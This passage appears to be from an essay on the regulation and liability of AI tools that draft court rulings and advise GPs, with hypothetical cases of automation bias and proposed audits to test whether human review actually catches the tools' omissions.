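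Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025, which binds most of the country's courts, lets judges choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped to write it. Either way, the court's system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. If every ruling carried a notice, people might soon stop reading it, but auditors could still use the record to find the rulings they need to examine.

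### When advice to a GP counts as a medical device

In Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A program that recommends a drug for a particular patient would normally qualify, while an electronic textbook would not. The British rules are based on an older EU directive and put much decision-support software in Class I, which lets makers declare their own compliance. The same program could need an outside assessment before sale in France.

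Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, note-taking tools that summarise consultations are likely to count as medical devices because they do more than transcribe. Practices must also assess the risks of the health software they introduce and keep a log of hazards. Most of these requirements do not apply to a general chatbot if its maker does not offer it for medical use, even though such chatbots are the tools GPs can most easily start using on their own.

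Under the American 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, and so avoids review by the Food and Drug Administration, if it meets several conditions. One is that it does not analyse medical images or signals. Another is that it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

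This rule lets the doctor's review replace the regulator's. It works if doctors can tell from the displayed sources whether the advice is right. The doctors who tried CORA could read its sources, but the sources misled some of them. Under a better legal test, the supplier would have to show that typical users catch a reasonable share of the tool's errors when its sources are on the screen. This would take an experiment like the one Chanda and colleagues ran, which is cheap compared with a clinical trial.

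### Who is liable

The General Medical Council holds British doctors responsible for the decisions they take when they use AI. If a patient sues in England, the court asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and whether that body's view stands up to logical analysis. The same test applies whether the doctor followed the tool or ignored it, but the evidence would differ.

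A GP who followed wrong advice cannot defend herself simply by blaming the software. She would need other doctors to say that they might reasonably have done the same, which becomes easier as more of them use the tool. If she instead ignored correct advice, the patient's lawyer can produce a timestamped alert. Doctors who worry about lawsuits may therefore come to see agreeing with the software as safer, even when they have good reasons to disagree, and better records could strengthen this effect.

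NHS GPs in England don't usually pay such compensation themselves because a state scheme covers their NHS work, but they can still face a complaint or investigation. Patients may also have a claim against the supplier. A 2024 EU directive makes producers liable for defective software without proof of negligence, and will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would still normally have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, which is difficult if a doctor reviewed and agreed with the advice.

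In many countries, by contrast, the law protects judges from being sued over their rulings. A litigant's main remedy is an appeal, and serious carelessness can lead to discipline, but neither helps a litigant who doesn't know that a tool left out her argument.

### A judge who signs a complete file

Suppose a court in an EU country uses a tool that reads the file in each eviction case and drafts an order with reasons. It is early 2028, and the tool is new enough for the high-risk duties to apply. A tenant without a lawyer has sent the court a six-page letter. On page five, she explains that she withheld two months' rent because the heating was broken, which could reduce what she owes under local law. The tool's draft mentions the arrears but not the heating.

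The judge has ten minutes, in which she reads the draft, confirms that the three rulings it cites are real, corrects a date and signs. She has completed her training on automation bias, and she could have rejected the draft. The tenant received a notice that the court uses AI. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, says that an organisation chart does not prove oversight and that the evidence should include a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happened. This court could produce all of these even though nobody with the power to decide the case has considered the tenant's defence.

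Counting how often judges change the drafts would not reveal the problem. Suppose two courts each receive 1,000 drafts, 50 of which leave out an argument that a party made. Judges in each court edit 200 drafts, so both courts can report that judges changed 20% of them. In one court the edits restore 40 of the 50 missing arguments, while in the other they restore five and the rest of the edits correct dates and spelling.

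An audit could tell the courts apart:

1. The court saves the tool's original draft next to the signed order.
2. A lawyer reads only the parties' papers in a random sample of cases and lists every argument that needs an answer.
3. The lawyer compares the list with the draft and the order, and counts how many of the tool's omissions the judge repaired.

The sample would have to be large. If 5% of drafts omit an argument, 200 files will contain about ten such drafts. If judges repaired four of those ten, the true share of omissions that judges repair could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 74%. A lawyer spending 30 minutes on each file would need 100 hours to review all 200. The court could use those hours better by sampling more heavily from cases in which one side had no lawyer, since nobody else is likely to notice omissions there.

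Article 26 would not guarantee that the evidence survives. It requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months, but an appeal can take longer. A log might also record that the tool produced a draft but not include the draft's text.

### A GP who clicks "accept"

Suppose a 62-year-old woman tells her GP that she is always tired, and a blood test shows she is low on iron. At her age, low iron can be a sign of bowel cancer, so the GP enters a plan to test her stool for hidden blood. The practice's software recommends iron tablets and another blood test in three months, and marks the stool test as unnecessary.

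Suppose a GP can accept the software's recommendation with one click but must type a reason to override it. If she overrides six recommendations a day and each reason takes 90 seconds, she spends nine minutes a day typing reasons, which is nearly a whole appointment. Her practice also circulates a monthly chart of how often each doctor overrides the software. When she is running late and a recommendation looks plausible, she accepts it. The patient's record then shows that a clinician reviewed the advice and agreed with it, even though she may have accepted it partly to save time.

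This is over-reliance, but it can't be seen in the final record, which looks the same as the record of a doctor who never thought of the stool test. The practice would need to save her plan from before the advice appeared, the advice, and the final plan. A second doctor could then rate the two plans for a sample of patients without knowing which came first. The sample should include patients whose plans did not change, or the audit would miss good advice that doctors ignored. Where possible, the second doctor should also see some of the patients, as in the Nigerian study.

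The practice could test whether doctors are free to disagree by letting half of them, chosen at random, reject suggestions without typing a reason for a few weeks. If those doctors rejected many more suggestions, and the second doctor thought most of the rejections were right, the requirement to type a reason had been discouraging disagreement. Asking for a short reason for a sample of both acceptances and rejections would remove the imbalance and keep some of the explanations.

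GPs may resist an audit like this. If the patient turned out to have cancer, the saved plan would show that her doctor had thought of the right test and then dropped it, which is worse for the doctor in court than having no record. A health service that wants doctors to keep honest records would need to keep audit results out of performance rankings and, as far as the law allows, out of disciplinary proceedings. It could not promise, and should not try, to keep the patient's own record from her.
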